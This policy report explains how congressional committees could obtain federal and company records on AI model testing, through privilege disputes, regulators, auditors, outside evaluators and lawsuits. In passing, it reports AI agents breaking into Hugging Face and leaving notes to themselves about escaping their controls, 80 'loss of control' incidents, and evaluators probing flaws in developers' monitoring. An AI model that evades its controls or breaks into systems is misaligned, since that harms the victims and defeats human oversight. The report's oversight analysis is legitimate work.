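President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gives instructions to agencies but imposes no duties on AI developers. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create two things within 60 days:

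- a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the NSA's director labels a model a "covered frontier model"
- a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking the order.

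Other laws can still bind a developer. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both down worldwide within hours. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Developers would remember that episode when deciding whether to join the voluntary review.

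The order does little for Congress because it requires no reports to committees and lets the government accept nondisclosure terms when a developer provides a model. Neither the companies nor the administration has to release the test results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August, officials briefed a handful of technology companies on the finished framework and told them it would stay private (Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). A committee needs the framework to know which test records should exist. More than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked for it to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

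### What members have asked for

Members of Congress sent several requests about federal AI testing in 2026. The table shows the main ones.

| Date | From | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 | Elizabeth Warren, ranking member of Senate Banking | A hearing with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries | None known |
| June 18 | Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House | An explanation of the tests behind the action against Anthropic | June 26 |
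| June 26 | Senator Ted Budd, a Republican | Permission for CAISI to keep publishing research | None |
| August 3 | Five Democratic senators | Answers on how the administration restricts AI models | 30 days after receipt |
| October | Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, House ranking members | A private briefing on AI use in the White House | November 11 |

The June 18 letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), came closest to requesting evaluation records. The four members asked Commerce to "explain the technical evaluations and red team reports" behind its decision. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) They also asked who had prepared the reports and requested the results of any tests Commerce had run on other companies' models against the same standard. Those results could show whether Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous or whether Commerce had singled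 the company out. But the letter did not ask for copies of the reports, so Commerce could explain them without handing them over.

No reply from Commerce appears to be public. As of August 3, the five senators still described the original national security concern as undisclosed, though it had later been characterized as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. In their letter (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), they ask nine questions about policies, legal powers and responsibilities. They offer the administration a classified annex for sensitive answers but do not request any test reports.

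*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still seeking answers on October 6 about industry influence on the unreleased framework. In a letter published by his office, Senator Budd (2026) praised CAISI's public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked the White House to let such work continue. Publishing evaluations would spare Congress a dispute over access, but would give it only summaries.

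Raskin and Garcia's request was mostly about Trump's use of chatbots. They also asked about past incidents that had caused concern, and suggested that a chatbot's faulty advice might have contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Neither they nor the White House appears to have announced a briefing since.

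None of these letters carried a committee's authority. In a letter released through the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked the Republican chair to hold a hearing because she could not call one herself. No chair appears to have publicly made a formal demand for CAISI's records, so these requests are weak evidence of how the administration would treat one.

### How accommodation works

When a committee formally demands records, Congress and the executive branch normally negotiate over what the agency will share and on what terms, a process lawyers call accommodation. Its main legal basis is *United States v. AT&T* (1977), a case about records held by a private company.

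In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had requested its help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued the company to stop it, arguing that a leak could expose intelligence targets. The subcommittee's chairman, John Moss, joined the case to defend the subpoena. The federal appeals court in Washington first sent the two sides to negotiate.

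The department and the subcommittee agreed on most points. The department would provide memoranda about the wiretaps with identifying details removed, but the subcommittee wanted to check the edited versions against the originals. In 1977 the court assigned that check to the trial judge, who could compare a sample in private. The court rejected both the department's claim that the executive alone decides who sees national security records and Moss's claim that courts had no power to review the subpoena. It held that each branch has a constitutional duty to seek an "optimal accommodation" of the other's needs.

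The case matters for AI because developers may hold records that the government considers secret. Suppose the NSA sends OpenAI the results of its classified tests, and a committee subpoenas OpenAI's copy. OpenAI might be willing to comply, but the Justice Department could sue to stop it, as it did with AT&T. A committee should therefore ask a developer early which of its records came from the government.

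An agency usually first offers a briefing. If the committee wants more, the agency may offer summaries, edited copies or supervised reading of the originals. Under a 1982 memorandum by President Reagan, which still shapes executive practice, only the president can authorise a claim of executive privilege, and only after negotiations have failed. Agencies can therefore withhold documents for months by citing "confidentiality interests" without anyone making a formal claim. A committee can limit this by setting a date by which the agency must produce each document or explain in writing why it won't.

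A committee seeking records of the tests behind the Anthropic decision could first request a list of every test, with its date and result. It could then ask for supervised access to the full reports, and later for copies without working exploits. If these records answered its questions about what the models could do, it could leave the internal advice to the Commerce secretary for later. If it began with the secretary's emails, it would spend its first months on the documents most likely to provoke a privilege claim.

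### The grounds for withholding

The strongest form of executive privilege is the presidential communications privilege, which covers advice to the president and much of the work that close White House advisers do to prepare it. The Senate committee that sought President Nixon's tapes lost in court in 1974 because it could not show that they were "demonstrably critical" to its work.

This privilege could keep Congress from learning much of how the Anthropic decision was made. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. CAISI appears to have tested at least one of the models days before the shutdown, but its findings seem to have had little influence. Its test results should be much easier to obtain than White House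 messages, because the privilege does not generally cover agency technical staff. The results would show Congress what the models could do, though perhaps not why Commerce acted.

The deliberative process privilege covers advice and drafts that officials write before a decision, so that they can argue frankly and change their minds. It does not normally cover facts that an agency can separate from the advice. For example, it would normally cover a memo recommending export controls but not a table of CAISI's scores. Committees dispute whether agencies can use this privilege against Congress. In 2016, federal judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that they can, in a case about Operation Fast and Furious, a failed federal gun-trafficking investigation. She still ordered the Justice Department to release records because it had already published much of what they contained.

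Agencies also resist sharing files from open investigations, since a leak could warn suspects or make a prosecution look political. In 2023 President Biden's lawyers made a similar argument when House Republicans subpoenaed a former White House counsel about classified documents that a special counsel was investigating (CNN's *White House tees up a fight with GOP over subpoena* (2023)). The June 2026 order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. If prosecutors opened a case on one of the summer's break-ins, they would probably refuse to share their files. A committee could still seek the developer's own incident file directly.

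Classification restricts who may see a record, but it does not automatically entitle an agency to withhold it from Congress. Members do not need security clearances, though their staff do, and committees have secure rooms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included a classified annex in its November report on Chinese AI models, so at least one committee already handles classified material about AI. Federal law also requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Jim Himes, who is likely to chair the House committee, may therefore have a better chance of seeing the NSA's results than Garcia does.

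The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's transcript does not become classified just because the NSA has tested the same model. Classification rules also require officials to mark which paragraphs of a document are classified, so a committee can ask for the unclassified paragraphs immediately. But a member who has read the classified paragraphs can't safely discuss them in public, which makes it harder to persuade colleagues to change the law.

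### Requests without a chair's backing

Agencies still rely on a May 2017 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, when they handle requests from individual members of Congress. Under that opinion, an agency may choose to answer ranking members' letters but has no duty to negotiate, because ranking members normally have no delegated power to conduct oversight.

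Chuck Grassley, then the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that every member needs information to vote on laws. The White House replied that it would try to help individual members, and the Justice Department took a softer tone in a second opinion in 2019, but neither gave members a way to force an answer.

Democratic administrations have also used the 2017 position. In December 2022 a lawyer for President Biden, Richard Sauber, told the incoming Republican chairmen Jim Jordan and James Comer that they would have to resend their requests once the new House met (CNN's *White House tells GOP chairmen they'll have to restart oversight requests* (2022)). Sauber wrote that their earlier letters had not been part of the process to which "constitutional accommodation obligations apply", according to The Independent's *White House tells top House Republicans to hold their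 horses*. Democrats can expect the same answer to their 2026 letters. They could prepare new versions for January, signed by chairs and rewritten to ask for documents.

Members have a firmer basis for requesting agency records under a 1928 law, now section 2954 of title 5 of the US Code. When seven members of House Oversight or five members of Senate Homeland Security make a request, the agency "shall submit" information on any matter within the committee's jurisdiction. These members do not need the chair's support, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Casar and his co-signers on House Oversight would need at most three more colleagues to ask Commerce for CAISI's results without waiting for January.

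It is much less clear that they could make Commerce comply. In February 2017 Democrats on House Oversight used the law to ask the General Services Administration for records about the Washington building it leased to Trump's company for a hotel. The agency refused, relying on the Justice Department's position, and the members sued. A trial judge dismissed their case in 2018, but in December 2020 the appeals court in Washington ruled that they had the right to sue.

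On May 15, 2023, the Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, in a case by then called *Carnahan v. Maloney*. The question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Carnahan v. Maloney*, was whether individual members have standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. The members then dropped their lawsuit. On June 26 the justices vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed, with Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissenting in part, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 22-425*. More than six years after their request, the members had no binding ruling in their favour, and Trump's company had already sold the lease.

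Senate Democrats used the same law on July 30, 2025, to ask for the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Chuck Schumer, their leader, called the request "a formal exercise of congressional power under federal law" (Axios' *Democrats invoke rare Senate rule to force release of Epstein documents* (2025)). The request did not get them the full files, and less than four months later Congress passed a separate law to force their release.

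Export control law gives Congress another way to obtain records, and it may suit the Anthropic case better. The Export Control Reform Act requires information obtained under it to go to a committee with jurisdiction when the committee's chair or ranking member asks. The two main committees are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, where Warren is the ranking member. Commerce could argue that it did not "obtain" its own test reports under the Act, but that argument would be weaker for technical material Anthropic submitted while trying to get the controls lifted.

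### How long disputes take

Committees that sue the executive seldom get quick results, as past disputes show.

| Dispute | Start | Main result | Time to that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious records | October 2011 subpoena | Court-ordered release in April 2016; settlement in May 2019 | 4½ years; more than 7½ to settle |
| Don McGahn's testimony | April 22, 2019 subpoena | Private interview on June 4, 2021 | 774 days |
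| Epstein files | July 30, 2025 request from senators | Disclosure law on November 19, 2025 | 112 days |

In Operation Fast and Furious, federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns, hoping to trace the guns to Mexican drug cartels, and lost track of many of them. The Justice Department falsely told Congress in February 2011 that this had not happened. The House Oversight Committee then sought records showing how officials had responded as the truth came out. President Obama claimed executive privilege in June 2012, and the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt and sued in August. The dispute ran through five Congresses and was settled long after Obama left office.

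Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, was an important witness to Trump's efforts to control the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump told him not to testify, and the House Judiciary Committee sued. One appeals panel ruled that courts could not hear the case, but the full appeals court disagreed. Another panel then found that no law gave the House a right to sue, and the full court agreed to reconsider that ruling. The parties settled before the full court ruled. McGahn answered questions after Trump had left office, and the House still lacked a final ruling on its right to sue.

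The law that lets the Senate take a private company to court generally excludes federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf. Holding an official in contempt also does little, because the Justice Department would have to prosecute someone who was following the president's instructions.

These delays are especially serious for AI. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 after talks with the administration, and by September it had submitted a newer model, Astra, for government review. If major models continued to arrive every three months, about eight would come out during a delay as long as McGahn's. A committee might still learn how an agency handled an old incident, but the records would come too late to help it judge the models then in use.

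A statute can work faster, as the Epstein files show. Congress almost unanimously passed a law giving the Justice Department 30 days to publish nearly all its unclassified records on Epstein. By the deadline, December 19, 2025, the department had published only part of the material. Senators complained about missing records and heavy redactions, and Schumer proposed that the Senate sue, according to Fox News. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, called the claim that the department was hiding information about Trump "completely false", Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 the department released more than three million pages.

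In March, House Oversight subpoenaed Attorney General Pam Bondi to testify about her department's compliance, after five Republicans joined every Democrat on the committee in voting for it. The department called the subpoena "completely unnecessary" because lawmakers could already read unredacted files at its offices (States Newsroom, *US House panel subpoenas Attorney General Pam Bondi on Epstein investigation*, 2026). Journalist Katie Phang also sued for full disclosure, and Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to disclose more (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Phang v. Blanche*, opinion of June 25, 2026). The department did not fully do so, according to *DOJ Under Todd Blanche Fails to Disclose Epstein Files (Again)* by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that favours release.

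The law still produced an enormous amount of material within months. A similar law for AI could be narrower, because it would only need to require that CAISI's reports go to the relevant committees, without making exploits public. It would have to cover classified reports explicitly, because a law limited to unclassified records, like the Epstein statute, would miss the NSA's results. It would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and AI testing draws far less public attention than the Epstein case did.

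### Leverage without a court

Congress controls agencies' money and can attach conditions to it. In the defence policy law for 2026, it held back a quarter of the travel budget for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon provided unedited video of its attacks on suspected drug boats. A spending law could hold back part of the Commerce secretary's office budget until the committees received CAISI's test reports.

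Congress should avoid cutting CAISI's own funding. About $10 million of that funding this year comes from regular appropriations, and the rest is its share of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. If Congress cut it, CAISI could lose staff who run the tests, while the White House officials who stopped it from publishing would lose nothing. Giving CAISI extra money with a reporting condition would work better. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and put its role into law, so it would be a natural place to add a duty to share test reports.

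The president also has to sign spending laws, and a standoff could shut down parts of the government. Congress's leverage over spending therefore works best for small requests that an administration would look foolish fighting, such as copies of the five testing agreements.

Nominations need only the Senate's approval, and Democrats will control the Senate from January. In July 2026, Sheldon Whitehouse published a list of unanswered requests to the Justice Department before the Senate considered Blanche, then acting attorney general, for the permanent job. Whitehouse had written to Blanche in late June and received no reply, according to his office's *Whitehouse Releases Outstanding DOJ Oversight Requests Ahead of Nomination Hearing* (2026). Whitehouse was in the minority and could do little more than embarrass Blanche. As a committee chair in 2027, he could refuse to schedule a hearing until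 the documents arrived.

For AI records, Maria Cantwell could do the same with nominees for senior Commerce posts, including the director of NIST, but not with the head of CAISI, who does not need Senate approval. This leverage also depends on a suitable vacancy, and an administration can leave an acting official in a job for months. Senators would do best to ask for the records before the hearing, because a nominee's promise to "work with the committee" is hard to enforce after the vote.

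Congress can also set reporting deadlines in law. An agency may still miss them, but the committee no longer has to argue that it has a right to the information, and it can cite a missed deadline to justify putting a condition on funding or delaying a nominee. Statutory deadlines may be the most useful tool for getting routine test results, which Congress will need every few months for as long as companies keep releasing models.

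### The executive's case

The White House has already begun to contest the investigations planned for 2027. On November 9 its counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Garcia, who had told Trump officials to "lawyer up." Scharf said Garcia had also discussed gathering information for possible prosecutions. Citing *Watkins* and *Mazars*, he argued that Congress must pursue a legislative task and leave criminal prosecution to the executive and the courts (RedState's *White House Fires Back at Democrats' 'Lawyer Up' Threat* (2026)).

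Scharf also warned that attempts to intimidate federal officials "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Garcia replied that Congress's authority comes from the Constitution, "not from the permission of the White House" (RadarOnline, *Congress Oversight Probes Into Trump Administration Officials*, 2026). Two days before the letter, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to investigate Democrats' threats against his officials. Blanche has declined to rule out criminal inquiries into lawmakers, though he accepts that Congress can conduct legitimate oversight. The Speech or Debate Clause should protect Garcia when he issues a subpoena, but it does not cover his television interviews.

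Scharf is right that a committee cannot act as a prosecutor. Garcia's remarks helped him make that point, but a court would give more weight to the committee's stated purpose than to its chairman's interviews. *Mazars* is less useful to the White House in a dispute over CAISI's test reports, because they are official records about companies' products, not a president's personal papers. House Science could request the reports to help it decide whether CAISI needs more money or a legal right to test models, which is plainly a legislative purpose.

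The broader constitutional argument, which presidents of both parties make, deserves more respect. Sauber accused House Republicans in 2023 of "Congressional harassment of the President to score political points". Officials who expect a hostile committee to read every draft may stop writing down their doubts. That would be a loss at CAISI, where testers should be able to tell a superior that a model looks dangerous before they are sure. A committee can reduce this risk by requesting test data and final reports but not early drafts.

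The administration can also argue that companies voluntarily give CAISI unreleased models with weakened safeguards, and that they could stop if the results leaked from Congress. The government would then know less about the next model, and Congress would have fewer records to request. Developers have other reasons to cooperate, including what Commerce did to Anthropic in June. Still, a committee that wants the tests to continue should accept limits on copying and publication, and it should consult the developer before quoting a report on an unreleased model.

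## Getting company records through regulators, auditors, evaluators and courts

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's records end up outside the two companies. Regulators can order a developer to hand over its files, outside evaluators work in its offices, and the victims of a break-in have server logs. A committee can ask any of them for their records, which may be quicker than fighting the developer. But each holder collected records for its own purposes and may not have the ones Congress most wants.

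### What regulators have demanded

The most useful regulator for Congress is probably the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are binding demands for documents or answers that an agency can make before it decides whether to sue. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Neither company appears to have said what it has handed over since.

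The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct, so its staff will want to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what employees knew. Incident files would help with that, but training logs might not, and the FTC may never have asked for them. A committee could request copies of the two demands to see which records the FTC expects to receive. The demands should contain few company secrets because the FTC wrote them.

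In June, 42 state attorneys general also subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including children, health data and its models' tendency to flatter users, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. The subpoena predated the summer's break-ins, but it could have produced test results on how the models treat users.

In August, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve records related to the Hugging Face break-in. The group, led by Iowa, also told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show they were under control (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the demand covers notes the agent left itself about escaping its controls. Casar asked OpenAI about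 similar notes a week later, and it is unclear whether the company answered him.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in early autumn while investigating the break-in and other cybersecurity incidents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Less than two months later, he sued the company. In the complaint, he says the full extent of its violations is still unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Either way, a committee should not assume that a regulator has all of a company's records just because it has subpoenaed them.

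### When the FTC can share company secrets

The rules on sharing company records with Congress come largely from lawsuits in which companies tried to stop the FTC from handing theirs over. In October 1975, House Democrat John Moss asked the FTC for data on Ashland Oil's natural gas reserves. He wrote as an ordinary member, and the FTC treated his letter as a public records request and refused. Later that month he asked again as a subcommittee chairman, and the FTC agreed.

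Ashland sued to stop the FTC from giving its trade secrets to Congress. The FTC Act barred the agency from making trade secrets public, and the company argued that anything Congress received would inevitably become public. In *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the FTC could give trade secrets to Congress in response to a subpoena or a formal request, because courts must presume that committees will handle them responsibly. The court did not decide what would happen if a committee plainly intended to publish them.

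Exxon and two other companies then asked for ten days' warning before the FTC gave Congress data on their uranium holdings. In *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), the D.C. Circuit refused to require a delay that could obstruct an investigation. But it required the FTC to release trade secrets only on a proper formal request or subpoena, and to warn Congress that they are confidential. It also allowed FTC staff to discuss in general terms what data the agency has before a formal request. Committee staff can therefore call the agency to learn what it has, then write a more precise demand.

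In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the D.C. Circuit wrote that the FTC "may not deny Congress access to confidential documents", even if they contain trade secrets. This goes a little further than the earlier cases, in which the FTC was willing to share records and companies were trying to stop it. None of the three cases tested what happens when the FTC itself refuses. In *Ashland*, the government's lawyer declined to say whether other agencies had to obey a request that fell short of a subpoena. A chair who expects resistance should therefore send a subpoena.

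About two months after the *Owens-Corning* decision, Congress amended the FTC Act's disclosure rules. The current version does not prevent the FTC from giving a committee material it obtained through investigative demands, but the FTC must immediately notify the owner of anything marked confidential. The law sets no waiting period. OpenAI would learn that a committee wanted its files and could ask the committee for confidentiality terms, but it would have no veto.

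The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company secrets without legal authority. They can face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The FTC Act's provision on committees should protect FTC staff. Some other agencies have similar provisions. For example, a Justice Department opinion quotes a car safety law that protects trade secrets but gives officials no authority to withhold them from committees. An official at an agency without such a provision may reasonably want a subpoena before handing over anything.

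Covington points out that the FTC's promises of confidentiality are important because the agency often relies on companies to submit information voluntarily. That reason for secrecy is weaker here, because OpenAI and Anthropic must answer the October demands whether or not they trust Congress. They might still fight harder over the scope of the demands if they expected a committee to get the documents.

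Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the law. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. He could argue that sharing files would damage an open investigation. A February 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law, so the White House could probably tell him to refuse. The committee would then face the same slow bargaining as with any other agency.

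State officials have no duty to share their files with Congress. In 2016 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts over their investigations of ExxonMobil. Both refused, arguing that Congress had no authority over state law enforcement, and the committee never enforced the subpoenas. Bonta may be more willing to help, because he has joined other attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models. But state confidentiality laws could limit what he can share, and he may not want to reveal his evidence before a trial.

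### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Section 717 of title 31 of the US Code requires it to evaluate a programme when either chamber orders an evaluation or a committee with jurisdiction requests one. In practice, GAO gives requests from ranking members the same priority as those from chairs, so Democrats could have requested evaluations in 2026 without waiting for a majority.

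Section 716 gives GAO a right to inspect agency records. If an agency stalls, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can send a written request, and the agency has 20 days to describe what it is withholding and why. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and the president, and sue 20 days later. But it can't sue over records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The president or the White House budget director can also block a suit over some records of internal advice or law enforcement by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work.

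GAO rarely sues. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its case for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and GAO did not appeal. GAO is most useful when an agency is willing to cooperate. At CAISI, for example, GAO's auditors could compare the testing agreements with the records that developers supplied. The committee would normally get a report, often after a year or so, instead of the records.

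GAO can subpoena records from a private company such as OpenAI or Anthropic only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them. Many federal contracts give it access, but only to records that directly pertain to the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court held that GAO could not use Merck's government contracts to inspect records of the drug company's general research and marketing costs. A Pentagon contract with an AI developer might similarly let GAO examine records of the contracted work, but not the company's file on an unrelated break-in.

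Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies. They can see nearly all of their own agency's records and can subpoena documents from private companies, but only for reviews of that agency's programmes and operations. A company is usually connected to those programmes through a contract, a grant or a law that the agency enforces. Without such a connection, an inspector general has no general power to examine how a developer tests its models.

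In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reported. The inspectors general responsible for those agencies could examine the agencies' server logs. As part of a security review, they could probably also subpoena OpenAI's transcripts of those visits, though not its records of other incidents.

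A committee can ask an inspector general for such a review but can't order one. The president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. An inspector general may be reluctant to investigate a major AI company if they expect the White House to object.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Some of the people best placed to understand a developer's records now work for outside evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing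 what Anthropic removed.

A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample the model at different stages of training and see records of its runs and of the monitoring for misbehaviour. This access is probably the closest any outsider has come to seeing a training log. The table gives the limits on METR's arrangement at Anthropic and on four others at the two companies.

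| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems that Anthropic's risk teams use | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence |
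| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of models' alignment after their main training | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose that the company declined to confirm something. Still, an engineer's account of an ignored warning might never appear in Apollo's report if no document supports it.

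The evaluators at OpenAI also have no access to Slack, where employees message one another, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a committee would expect to find much of the record of an incident in Slack.

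Evaluators' public reports can still help a committee decide what to demand. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). A committee could ask Anthropic for those passages and answers, and the company would have trouble calling that request vague or burdensome.

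### Should a committee subpoena an evaluator?

A committee could subpoena METR or Apollo like any other private organisation, and their confidentiality agreements would not override the subpoena, but it might obtain few records. METR (2026) disclosed that after one of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, Anthropic received the 26-page report, while some METR staff received a redacted copy and the rest received none. In a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research used company devices that never left the building (Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that the company could redact.

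METR also keeps its embedded team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers, including those who work with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If the team keeps its notes on Anthropic's computers, METR could truthfully answer a subpoena by saying it doesn't have them. The team's six members could still testify about what they saw.

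It would be better to subpoena the two companies for the 26-page and 61-page reports. Both companies know which documents these are and could find them in minutes. They might want to redact details of unfixed weaknesses. OpenAI would have less reason to withhold details of the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, because it says it has patched them all, although the evaluators have not verified this.

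Surprise subpoenas to evaluators could also reduce evaluators' future access to companies. The companies let these researchers in voluntarily, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. If a committee started collecting evaluators' notes, developers could ban note-taking or choose less inquisitive evaluators, and employees might stop speaking frankly to them. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to end access altogether because they have agreed to independent assessments under a White House accord, but the accord is voluntary.

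Public testimony is much less burdensome than a document subpoena. METR's president gave the Senate detailed evidence in September without handing over OpenAI's files. A committee should probably save document subpoenas for cases where a developer has refused to produce a record that the evaluator holds, or where the developer and evaluator give conflicting accounts.

### Contractors and victims

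Testing contractors are more promising targets for a document subpoena because they may run the systems used for the tests. A committee could put Casar's September question about network logs to Irregular, Anthropic's contractor, and demand any logs that exist. Anthropic blamed a faulty test setup, which may make Irregular defensive but also gives it a reason to produce records showing who was responsible for which settings.

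Companies often delete network logs after a few weeks or months, and Anthropic's earliest incident was in April. Incoming chairs should therefore send preservation requests to contractors now, without waiting to see what the developers produce.

The victims' records have a different advantage, which is that the victims can examine them without OpenAI's permission. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face's own server logs should show when the agents arrived, which credentials they used and what they took. The logs won't show what the models were trying to do or what OpenAI's staff knew, so the committee would still need OpenAI's transcripts and alerts.

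Victims have their own reasons for caution, such as duties to customers and embarrassment about weak security. They may also have business with developers. Anthropic, for example, has been in talks with Hugging Face about giving Hugging Face access as an evaluator. Committee staff should ask about such relationships before relying on a victim's account, though these talks are no reason to distrust Hugging Face's logs of an OpenAI break-in.

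### Records from lawsuits

A lawsuit may reveal facts as soon as the plaintiff's complaint becomes public. If the case reaches discovery, each side can also demand documents from the other. California's complaint against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had given Casar no count of similar incidents. Bonta is OpenAI's opponent in court, and it is unclear how many of the 80 came from subpoenaed records, but a committee can ask him for the list and then ask OpenAI to confirm or dispute each entry.

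Discovery is slower because OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the parties may spend months arguing over which documents are relevant. Judges commonly issue protective orders, which stop the parties from sharing confidential documents. A committee could subpoena a plaintiff who holds such documents, but the plaintiff would then have to choose between defying Congress and risking punishment by the court.

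The British Parliament created this problem for an American litigant in November 2018, when a House of Commons committee was investigating disinformation and Facebook's use of personal data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had refused to testify, and the company's internal emails were in the United States. But Six4Three, a small app developer, had obtained many of the emails through a lawsuit against Facebook in California, where a judge had sealed them.

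Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, was visiting London with access to the documents on his laptop. The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, sent Parliament's serjeant at arms to Kramer's hotel with an order to produce them. When Kramer did not comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned. He then handed over the documents. On December 5 the committee published about 250 pages, including emails showing that Facebook had let some favoured companies keep access to data about users' friends after cutting off others.

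Facebook could not stop the publication. It complained that Six4Three had selected the documents to support its lawsuit and that they were one-sided. That was a fair caution about litigation papers, but the emails were genuine and the public learned a lot from them. The California judge called what had happened "unconscionable" and ordered an examination of Kramer's laptop.

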